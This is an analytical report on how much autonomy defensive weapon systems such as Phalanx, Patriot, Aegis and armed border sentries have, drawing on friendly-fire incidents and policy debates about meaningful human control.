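| 28 km: comes over the horizon | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 18.5 km: Phalanx search radar picks it up | 62 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 9.3 km: tracking radar locks on | 31 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3.7 km: gun opens fire | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 2 km | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because the gun must start firing well before impact. If the ship detects the missile at the horizon, an operator has about 80 seconds to approve firing at the slower missile and about 27 seconds for the faster one. Either is enough for an alert operator to press a button. So when a ship detects a single missile early, speed alone doesn't force a navy to give up operator approval.

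A crew runs out of time when it detects a missile late or when several arrive together. If it first notices a missile at 5 kilometres, it has about 4 seconds before the gun should fire at the slower missile and little more than 1 second for the faster one. If a crew needs 20 seconds to check each target, checking six of the slower missiles in turn would take two minutes, but it has only 80 seconds. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres wouldn't help much, because it adds only about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one.

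### Aegis, Patriot, Iron Dome and Trophy

Systems that engage high-flying aircraft have more time. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radars to missiles that reach much farther than Phalanx. By the same formula, an aircraft at 10,000 metres comes over the horizon more than 400 kilometres away. If it flew at 300 metres a second, a radar with enough range would detect it more than 20 minutes before it arrived.

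Aegis can still run automatically in some circumstances. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, Bode and Watts (2021) report that the Aegis radar can track more than a hundred targets at once. They also suggest that Aegis probably needed more automation when it gained the ability to intercept ballistic missiles in 2005. The Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates short-range weapons and decoys on some American ships, has a similar range of settings, from advising the crew when to fire to firing by itself.

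Patriot, a land-based American system, is a better test of whether speed or the label drives autonomy, because its targets changed while its label didn't. The US Army declared it fully operational in 1985, and software upgrades in the late 1980s let it intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with long experience of Patriot, who judged ballistic missile engagements "too complex and time-limited" for direct human participation. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode against such missiles in both wars with Iraq. The speed of the new targets can explain this extra autonomy, but the unchanged label can't.

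In manual mode, an operator authorises each Patriot launch. In automatic mode, the operator makes the system ready after a report of an incoming threat, and it can then fire unless someone stops it within a few seconds. Bode and Watts also quote a description in which a human still makes the final launch decision. The two accounts are compatible only if that decision is the order to make the system ready, which may come before the crew knows exactly what the system will shoot at.

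Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is harder to classify. Bode and Watts quote a 2012 Human Rights Watch passage which said that, with such systems, people had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, if they had any role at all. Accepting a plan would be operator approval, but overriding one would only be supervision, so the description doesn't make clear which kind of control an Iron Dome crew has.

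Crews have the least time to react with Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. Nobody can approve or veto a shot in that time, so the crew's decision is whether to have the system on. An off switch could still be enough to make Trophy operator-supervised under the Pentagon's definition.

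### Why crews have left automatic modes off

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired. American rules treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the gun was normally in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

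The official investigation, released under the Freedom of Information Act (U.S. Navy, 2018), describes a crew that was less prepared than this suggests. The gun was still in stand-by, and its operator had left the combat centre on personal business. The officers on watch expected the fighter to fly past. When it turned toward the ship, less than five minutes before the first missile struck, they still had time to ready the gun if they had seen the danger. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* that the investigating admiral concluded the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

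Stark is therefore a poor example of deliberate restraint on the night, but Brindel's reason for normally using manual mode still counts as evidence. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that he would have been derelict to choose automatic mode, because friendly aircraft were common in the area and the rules of engagement aimed to avoid diplomatic incidents.

In July 2006, a missile fired by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah hit the Israeli warship Hanit off Lebanon and killed four sailors. The ship had a system that could automatically intercept incoming missiles and aircraft, but Ynetnews reported that the navy hadn't activated it because many Israeli aircraft were operating nearby. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles.

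The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) attributed the decision to the ship's captain, but a later inquiry found that an officer had switched off some defences about an hour earlier without telling him, according to Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. If the inquiry was right, this was partly a breakdown in discipline. Even so, the navy gave the same reason as Brindel, that a weapon that fires automatically is dangerous when friendly aircraft are around.

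Their worry was reasonable. In February 1991, during the first war with Iraq, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when a missile attack began. The battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar, and Jarrett's gun fired at the cloud. Four rounds hit Missouri, though nobody was hurt, and a British ship shot down the missile. (Manual control has its own risks: NavWeaps also describes a Japanese officer who fired too early in a 1996 exercise and brought down an American aircraft.)

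In these cases the officers limited the weapon because it might hit the wrong thing. They didn't give its defensive role as a reason. Short warning times explain why engineers built an automatic mode, but not why officers limit its use, since warning times are just as short when friendly aircraft are nearby. A captain who leaves the mode off accepts a greater risk from missiles in exchange for a smaller risk to friendly aircraft, and the balance can change from day to day.

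The British government connected the label to autonomy in a 2014 answer to Parliament that Bode and Watts quote. It stated that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every weapon release. A human also acquires the targets, except with "a small number of defensive anti-materiel systems" such as Phalanx. The defensive category therefore allows these systems to find targets, but not to fire without authorisation. The government did not specify whether a sailor must authorise each burst or whether switching the gun to automatic is enough. If a sailor had to authorise each burst, the Royal Navy was keeping a human in a role that the gun's automatic mode could fill.

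### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

Bode and Watts argue that human supervision of air defence has become meaningless, and that wide acceptance of this practice threatens efforts to require real human control over other weapons. They catalogued 28 systems, from ship guns to ballistic missile defences, which at least 60 states have operated. They recorded each system's automated functions and upgrades and, where they could, how fast it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They drew on manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks, the press and existing databases. They also studied accidents involving four of the systems in detail.

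Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had moved operators from controlling weapons to monitoring them. Monitoring is hard because someone who has had little to do for hours must notice a rare error within seconds and overrule a computer without necessarily understanding how it reached its result. Patriot's software has more than 3.5 million lines of code. Yet between the two wars with Iraq, the US Army became so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced crew training and assigned less experienced operators. Bode and Watts conclude that meaningful control requires more than a stop button. Operators also need to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them and be able to question the computer's output.

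A law requiring a human decision may not solve this. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 American law that lets missile defences use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision". Hawley thinks it has had little effect on air defence, because a crew can satisfy it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Congress wrote the law with strategic missile defences in mind, so it may not cover Patriot.

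The study has limits, several of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their products do, and states rarely publish the rules under which crews use them. The catalogue is therefore a better record of what the weapons can do than of what crews let them do. The detailed cases are all failures, so they help explain how supervision breaks down but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Some upgrades have also given operators more information. A camera on Crotale, a French short-range system, lets them see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

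Several short-range systems take about six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in so little time. They are right about a weapon that fires as soon as it can, because a faster system leaves a supervisor less time to object. But if the weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, a faster system gives the operator more time to decide, since one that reacts in six seconds can wait longer for an order than one that needs thirty.

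Their larger claim is about norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. They argue that armed forces have relied on minimal supervision for decades and have made it seem normal without any public decision to accept it. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would then have to overcome an existing, weaker standard. Some evidence supports this. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Since 2023, the American exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles has also covered weapons that defend robots. But both examples involve defensive weapons. A government justifying an autonomous strike weapon by pointing to the guns on its ships would be better evidence that the lower standard had spread.

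Supporters of automated air defence reply that speed leaves no alternative. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at current speeds there was "no other answer" but to use AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse, as in ship self-defence. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment, while people can put their judgment into the automation itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted these weapons because they target munitions rather than people, operate within tight settings and in fairly controlled surroundings, and let a human override them.

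The argument from speed is convincing for a missile a few kilometres away. But it doesn't rule out better training or telling crews about known faults, which are a large part of what Bode and Watts want. The argument from narrow settings depends on how narrow the settings are. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles covered types from around the world instead of just the known Iraqi threat, and the system mistook a British jet for an anti-radar missile.

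In more recent fighting, the number of targets and the strain on crews have mattered more. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the December 2024 accident to many causes, some of them systemic, and points to the stress that Red Sea deployments put on ships' combat centres. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that Phalanx crews switch to automatic when there are too many threats to handle, which suggests how such pressure could lead to more autonomy. How often crews reach that point is less clear. USS Spruance's total of 12 drones and four cruise missiles, for instance, covers a whole deployment, and its crew may have had plenty of time for each.

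Drones also weaken the argument from speed, because many of them are slow. One flying at 50 metres a second, 5 metres above the sea, would take about nine minutes to reach the ship after coming over the horizon. A crew has plenty of time to approve a shot at a single drone like that, so the case for automatic fire has to rest on large numbers, late detection or tired operators. A navy could partly deal with large numbers and tiredness by assigning more people, though that wouldn't help against a missile two seconds away.

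## Have defensive systems kept to a narrow list of targets?

Mostly they haven't. Engineers built Phalanx to stop low-flying missiles, and its current version can also engage speedboats, helicopters and slow drones. The United States has adapted one air-defence missile to sink ships, and Russia has fired another at ground targets. The American weapons still aim at equipment rather than at individual people, but people are often inside that equipment. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

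### How the lists grew

| Weapon | Original targets | Added targets | People inside the added targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on ships | Low-flying anti-ship missiles | Missiles at high altitude; from about 1999, small boats, helicopters, slow aircraft and drones | Yes, except in missiles and drones |
| Phalanx on land | Same gun as above | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, from 2005 | No |
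| SM-6 missile | Aircraft and cruise missiles | Ships, announced in 2016 | Yes |
| S-300 missile | Aircraft and missiles | Ground targets in Ukraine, reported from 2022 | Often |

The Phalanx gun's sensors kept its list of targets short, and the list grew when they improved. According to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS*, Block 0 was for anti-ship cruise missiles at low altitude, and Block 1 extended the gun's reach to missiles at high altitude. Both versions found targets by radar and checked their speed and course, which suited missiles much better than hovering helicopters. Block 1B added a thermal camera that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, lets the gun engage surface craft and slow or hovering aircraft.

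The defensive label didn't keep speedboats off the list of targets, and nobody had to broaden its meaning to include them. A speedboat full of explosives heading for a ship is already attacking it, so a gun that stops the boat is as defensive in function as one that stops a missile.

A weapon can be given new kinds of target without becoming more autonomous. The U.S. Navy's fact file describes Phalanx as automatically detecting, tracking and engaging anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. For boats, helicopters and drones, it mentions only an added ability to "counter" them with the help of its camera. That wording suggests that a sailor plays a larger part in firing at a boat than at a missile, though it doesn't rule out automatic fire at either.

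The US Army took less than a year to add mortar rounds and rockets to the targets of the Phalanx, a gun used to defend ships. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were firing these weapons at soldiers, who had only seconds to take cover, according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. The army's handbook *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011) dates the formal acceptance of the need to the last quarter of the 2004 fiscal year, which ended in September. The first two guns reached Iraq in May 2005, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. The ship version fires solid tungsten bullets, and any that miss fall into the sea. Over a town they would fall on people, so the land version fires explosive bullets that destroy themselves in the air. NavWeaps attributes this restraint to the risk of civilian and friendly casualties, which would be the same whether or not the gun was called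 defensive.

The SM-6 is a long-range missile that American warships have carried since 2013 to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles. In January 2016 a destroyer used one to sink a decommissioned frigate in a test, and the following month Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, announced that the missile could now attack ships. American crews had already fired earlier missiles of the same family at an Iranian missile boat in April 1988. Carter presented the new role as a way to strike enemy ships at long range and did not call it defensive.

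Russia took the S-300 further from its original purpose. In July 2022 the governor of Ukraine's Mykolaiv region reported that Russian forces were firing these anti-aircraft missiles at targets on land. The British Ministry of Defence judged that month that Russia was running short of missiles made for ground attack. It warned that S-300s would probably miss and kill civilians, because the missile wasn't designed for the role and its crews had little training in it. When a crew attacks a building, somebody has already chosen the location, so the S-300 was used against a new class of target but didn't select those targets.

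These changes resulted from a better camera, insurgents with mortars, a navy that wanted more ways to sink ships, and a shortage of other missiles. There is no sign that an official in any of these cases turned down a new target because it would make the weapon less defensive.

The current American rules would not have slowed the addition of new targets much either. Boats, helicopters and mortar rounds all count as materiel, and a crew that fires an SM-6 at a particular ship has chosen the target, so all of these uses could avoid senior review.

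### What "materiel only" protects

The American exemption for defensive systems is limited to materiel targets, so it excludes weapons that target people as such. Jets and speedboats count as materiel, so the limit doesn't protect the people inside them.

It also doesn't help a crew tell military equipment from civilian. The laws of war make that distinction, since a warship is a military objective by nature and a fishing boat normally isn't. But a radar measures speed, height and course, and by those measures an airliner approaching a ship can look much like a bomber. The safety of anyone flying near a defended ship or base therefore depends on whether the crew and its equipment identify the aircraft correctly.

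### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that all 290 people aboard died. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, and people have often blamed the Aegis computer for the shootdown.

The evidence suggests that the crew was mainly responsible for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes from detection to impact. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the plane accurately. The plane was climbing past 12,000 feet, and its transponder was sending a type of code that civil aircraft use, although military aircraft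 can send it too.

The ship's captain, Will Rogers, heard something different. One sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. His equipment may still have been set to the distance of the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and picked up another plane there. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The officer who passed this on to Rogers had the correct altitude on his screen but didn't check it. When someone called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat.

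Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats. He held his fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, against the advice of his air-defence officer, and fired when it was about 10 nautical miles away. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

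An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. An operator had entered the plane as "unknown-assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, apparently under a standing rule. A system set to fire at any approaching aircraft in that category could have fired earlier than Rogers did. Aegis also couldn't identify aircraft types, and the large screens Rogers used didn't show altitude.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that kept coming and didn't answer warnings would have looked hostile anyway. Both defended Rogers's decision to fire. Almost all their evidence came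 from the American side, since Iran had not supplied the flight recorder or wreckage.

The crew of Vincennes also had in mind the attack on USS Stark 14 months earlier, when Stark's crew mistook an aircraft for a friendly one and waited too long to defend their ship. After that attack, commanders in the Gulf received new rules making clear that they didn't have to be shot at before they responded. The crew of Vincennes, who were also defending their ship, fired on an aircraft that they mistook for a hostile one.

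### A Phalanx and a towed target

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific when the ship's Phalanx shot the aircraft instead of the target. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, both aviators ejected and were soon rescued, and one needed surgery for cuts to his face.

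A Japanese navy official at first suggested a mechanical problem, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japanese investigators blamed two officers. They said that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had confirmed the plane's position and that the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

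So a person gave this order too, but the gun's design made the error easy. Phalanx picks out objects by how they move, and a jet flying at 340 knots fits that profile at least as well as the target it is towing. Only the crew could know which of the two not to shoot. According to TWZ, the cameras on later versions help crews see what they are about to shoot. The upgrade that added boats and helicopters to the gun's targets therefore also made it easier to avoid hitting friendly craft.

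### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Automation played a much larger part in the Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated three incidents. In two, Patriot batteries fired on one American and one British aircraft, killing three aircrew. In the third, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed a Patriot radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

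Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars. This was a narrow list of targets, all of them uncrewed. But the system classified one of the jets as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile, and both types were on the list.

Misidentification is a serious problem for any rule based on types of target. The European Parliament's proposal would let weapons fire automatically at missiles but require a human decision for crewed aircraft. That rule alone would not have saved these crews, because the system would have treated their jets as missiles and nothing would have prompted anyone to apply the stricter requirement.

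The Defense Science Board found several causes. The electronic system for telling friends from enemies "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries got little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought such a design made sense for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine of them in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

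Those numbers make even a very accurate system dangerous. A system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for an incoming missile would, over 41,000 sorties, report about four friendly aircraft as missiles, alongside nine real missiles. Almost a third of the missiles it reported would be aircraft with people aboard. The actual rate of mistaken shots was lower, at two in 41,000, but the risk of leaving a weapon on automatic still grows with the number of friendly aircraft nearby, whatever the weapon's label.

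The full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't specify whether an operator approved either shot, so the public record doesn't establish that both shoot-downs were the work of an autonomous weapon. The board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

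### More recent cases

Faulty identification was again a factor on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its two aviators had ejected, and both survived. The other missile passed just behind the second jet. According to TWZ, the ship's crew had mistaken the aircraft for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The identification system had been failing for weeks, and sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Navy officers later acknowledged that the Aegis software that caused some of these problems was faulty on other ships too.

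The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible, because he decided to fire and had other information that should have stopped him. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how sailors tagged the two jets as "unknown" after wrongly concluding that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a quick order might have prevented the second launch, but the actual order came too late to prevent either.

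Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority attributed this to an operator of a short-range air-defence system who hadn't realigned the equipment after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator fired without getting the human approval that the rules required, and the system didn't prevent him from doing so.

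U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated on 2 March 2026 that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets. All six crew members survived. The phrase suggests missile batteries on the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported the next day, citing unnamed sources, that the main suspect was at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the incident was a human error and has little bearing on autonomous weapons.

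The same is probably true of the F-16 that went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the US military attributed the loss to another American aircraft and that the pilot survived. The Pentagon said it would now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire.

In the cases with the most deaths, people gave the order to fire. This doesn't show that automatic modes are safer, because crews have often left them off when friendly or civilian aircraft were nearby, so those modes have had fewer chances to hit such aircraft. In all of the cases, a person or software misclassified an aircraft. A person who has to approve the shot can catch that error only if he has better information than the system, or at least looks at the information it has. On the Vincennes, a screen a few feet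 from the captain showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

### Why individual people stayed off the list

People as such are the clearest example of a category never added to the target lists of American point-defence weapons. The U.S. Navy lists missiles, aircraft, boats and drones as targets for Phalanx, but not swimmers or soldiers on a beach. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has also excluded weapons that select people as targets from its exemption for defensive systems. That exclusion probably doesn't explain why Phalanx has no mode for targeting people, because the system had already gone 32 years without one when the directive appeared.

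Sensors can explain the first part of that period, since a radar that looks for fast objects isn't much use for finding a swimmer. They explain less after Block 1B, which had a thermal camera that could pick up a warm body, at least at short range. From about 1999, the navy could have tried to develop an automatic mode for use against people, and the directive that would discourage this did not exist for the next 13 years.

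The best explanation seems to be that crews don't need Phalanx to fire on people automatically. Someone swimming toward a ship or walking along a pier is slow enough for a sailor to shout a warning and, if necessary, use a rifle or machine gun. The laws of war are another reason against automation, because the gun would have to distinguish an attacker from a fisherman who had fallen overboard, and a thermal image of a head in the water would not help it do so.

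Cost can also keep a target off the list. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally doesn't intercept those heading for open ground. An interceptor costs far more than the rocket, which is enough to explain this without a theory about defensive weapons.

The American exemption may still help keep people off the list of targets in future, because a programme can avoid senior review by leaving out an automatic anti-personnel mode. But no programme is publicly known to have planned such a mode and dropped it to stay exempt.

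Calling a weapon system defensive doesn't by itself rule out human targets. South Korea's border sentry guns count as defensive in posture, but their sensors detect people.

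## How much autonomy do armed border sentries have?

Armed border sentries can find and track people on their own, but in almost all known uses a person has decided whether to shoot. Some ship guns with the same defensive label fire without waiting for approval. People on foot move slowly enough to give an operator time to decide, and buyers fear shooting the wrong people. These two reasons explain the difference better than the label does.

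Few armed border sentries exist. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, identified three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. Russian officials announced in 2014 that armed robots would guard some missile bases, but an announcement doesn't establish whether the robots entered service or who decides to fire them.

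### From detection to firing

All three models monitor an area with ordinary and infrared cameras, mainly detecting heat and movement. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, an entry in a trade directory, gives that gun a detection range for people of 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. According to SIPRI, none of the three can tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under clothing.

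The next step is a warning. With the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech, an operator takes over once the sentry has found someone and speaks to the person through the sentry's audio equipment. The Super aEgis II can question and warn people by itself through a speech interface.

| | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II | Sentry Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and year completed | Samsung Techwin, 2006 | DODAAM, 2010 | Rafael, 2007 |
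| Can it find people by itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fire by itself? | Disputed | Yes, in two of its three modes | Reportedly not |
| Known use | Trials in South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan; retired by 2017 | Air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Israel's boundary with Gaza |
| Who fires in known use? | An operator | An operator, according to DODAAM | An operator, with an officer's authorisation |

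Operators usually have time to make this decision. Someone running at 5 metres a second takes about seven minutes to cover 2.2 kilometres, while a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Operators have much less time to respond to a sniper or a mass rush at the fence.

### Does the SGR-A1 have an automatic mode?

South Korea's Commerce Ministry unveiled the SGR-A1 as a robot that could detect intruders and suppress them with a machine gun or rubber bullets. According to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, the commerce minister said the robot could replace soldiers guarding the front line against North Korean aggression.

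Samsung Techwin's *SGR series*, an undated sales brochure, describes a sentry that selects and tracks targets automatically or at an operator's direction. The weapon is optional, and an operator fires it remotely to hold off intruders until a "strike team" arrives. Nothing in the brochure suggests that the gun fires by itself.

Human Rights Watch (2012) reported that the South Korean sentry robot could not fire without a human command, but also quoted an engineering journal that said it "does have an automatic mode". *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a university report for the US Navy's research office as also saying that it has such a mode. Several of these reports could rest on the same early coverage, so their number may be weaker evidence than it seems.

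Velez-Green also relies on a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the robot. Yoo said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot can make the decision. But an engineer could say the same about a robot that lacks this ability, so the remark is weak evidence.

Samsung denied that the SGR-A1 had an automatic firing mode. In 2007 the company said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". SIPRI supported Samsung's account, reporting that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took control. Gibson (2010), in *Should killer robots be banned?*, accused South Korea of a "rhetorical U-turn" on fully autonomous border robots, which suggests that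 the official account had changed.

An early version of the SGR-A1 may have had an automatic firing mode that a later one lacked, or Samsung may have kept the mode and stopped talking about it. A robot that already tracks and aims at a person needs little more than a software change to fire unaided. Experts cited in TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* suggested that an operator could hack the robot to make that change. None of these accounts describes an SGR-A1 firing automatically at anyone.

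It is unclear how far the robot's deployment went. Army Technology, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported that the army began a trial in June 2010 at a guard post in the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the buffer between the two Koreas, and would install the robots at guard posts along the whole zone if the tests went well. According to SIPRI, the army never fielded them there because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. The two accounts are compatible if a trial doesn't count as fielding.

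### How operators fire the Gaza guns

Israel developed Sentry Tech, also called See-Shoot, around the time it withdrew from Gaza in 2005. Gabi Ashkenazi, then the departing deputy chief of the general staff, said the army would have to make up for the territory it was losing. Soldiers who could no longer patrol inside Gaza would need earlier warning from cameras and sensors. He also wanted to stop exposing patrols to booby traps and ambushes, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza*.

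The system has machine guns in small fortified posts along the fence, each under an armoured shield that operators can fold away remotely. Ground sensors and aircraft detect movement, and fibre-optic cables carry the pictures to a control room. According to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*, the soldiers who watched the screens in about 2010 were all young women. They looked for anyone suspicious approaching the fence and, if an officer authorised it, aimed and fired with a joystick. Microphones on the towers let them hear the shot. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes much the same arrangement at Nahal Oz, where soldiers controlled a camera and a machine gun from a windowless room a couple of miles from the post.

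Sentry Tech is therefore a remote-controlled gun with automatic surveillance, not an autonomous weapon. Press reports sometimes blurred this distinction. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opened by describing sensors that would shoot anything entering the border strip, then explained that an operator could authorise the shot. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (2007), a Defense News article, quoted the aim of a "truly closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system". The quotation goes on to define this as getting all the systems to work on one network, though the phrase alone sounds like removing the operator.

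These guns killed people even though humans had to authorise their use. According to The National, Israeli media estimated that they had killed several dozen Palestinians by 2010, while the army refused to give a number. The army admitted using them to kill at least two people several hundred metres inside Gaza. It enforced an unmarked no-go zone up to 300 metres deep, and critics accused it of shooting civilians who entered. One operator told the newspaper Haaretz that "ultimately it's for defence".

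A senior Israeli official explained the policy by saying, "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence." If operators treat everyone in the zone as a suspect, they apply something close to a machine's target profile, which mainly tests whether an object is a person and where that person is. An operator, unlike a heat sensor, can still notice a child or a farmer and hold fire. How often that happens depends on the army's orders and on what the officer will authorise.

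### Why does a person usually authorise fire?

The defensive label is the weakest of the four explanations considered here, since ship guns that fire by themselves are also called defensive. Armies have also long guarded borders with anti-personnel mines, which explode without anyone's authorisation. The South Korean minister and the Israeli operator both spoke of defence, but neither gave it as a reason for keeping a person at the trigger.

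Some people use the defensive label to argue for more autonomy. Velez-Green defends letting the SGR-A1 fire under supervision because it would guard a border rather than invade. He argues that waves of attackers, or simultaneous crossings at several points, could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot, and that a sniper could escape before an operator approves the shot. He would still restrict defensive robots by keeping them stationary and limiting their range so they can't strike deep into a neighbour's territory. But he concedes that a state could call a weapon defensive while preparing to use it offensively.

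The defensive label didn't clearly limit range in Israel either. The army considered adding anti-tank missiles to Sentry Tech, which would have extended the no-go zone from about 1.5 kilometres to several. It is unclear whether the army added them.

The best evidence on buyers' demands comes from the Super aEgis II. According to SIPRI, which relies on a 2015 BBC report, DODAAM first designed the gun to carry out the whole process itself, from detection to firing. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company offered three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In another, the gun fires under operator supervision. In the third, it fires with no live supervision. DODAAM said all its users had chosen the password mode.

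In this documented case, buyers left an available autonomous mode off, and their stated reason had nothing to do with whether the gun was defensive. But the evidence comes from a manufacturer with an interest in reassuring the public, covers very few buyers, and is more than a decade old. The buyers also didn't make DODAAM remove the autonomous modes. The trade directory still lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a feature, so a user could presumably change the setting later.

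Buyers said they feared mistakes, which plausibly explains their demands. Better sensors would prevent only some of these mistakes, because a "false alarm" can be a correctly detected person who shouldn't be shot. If 200 people approached a fence in a year and two were attackers, a gun that detected all 200 and fired every time would shoot 198 people who weren't attacking.

Sensors can also miss people. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) claimed that South Korea halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ because the sensors failed to detect refugees and soldiers trying to cross. The claim is poorly sourced. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain human authorisation, because an operator can't authorise a response to someone the sensors missed.

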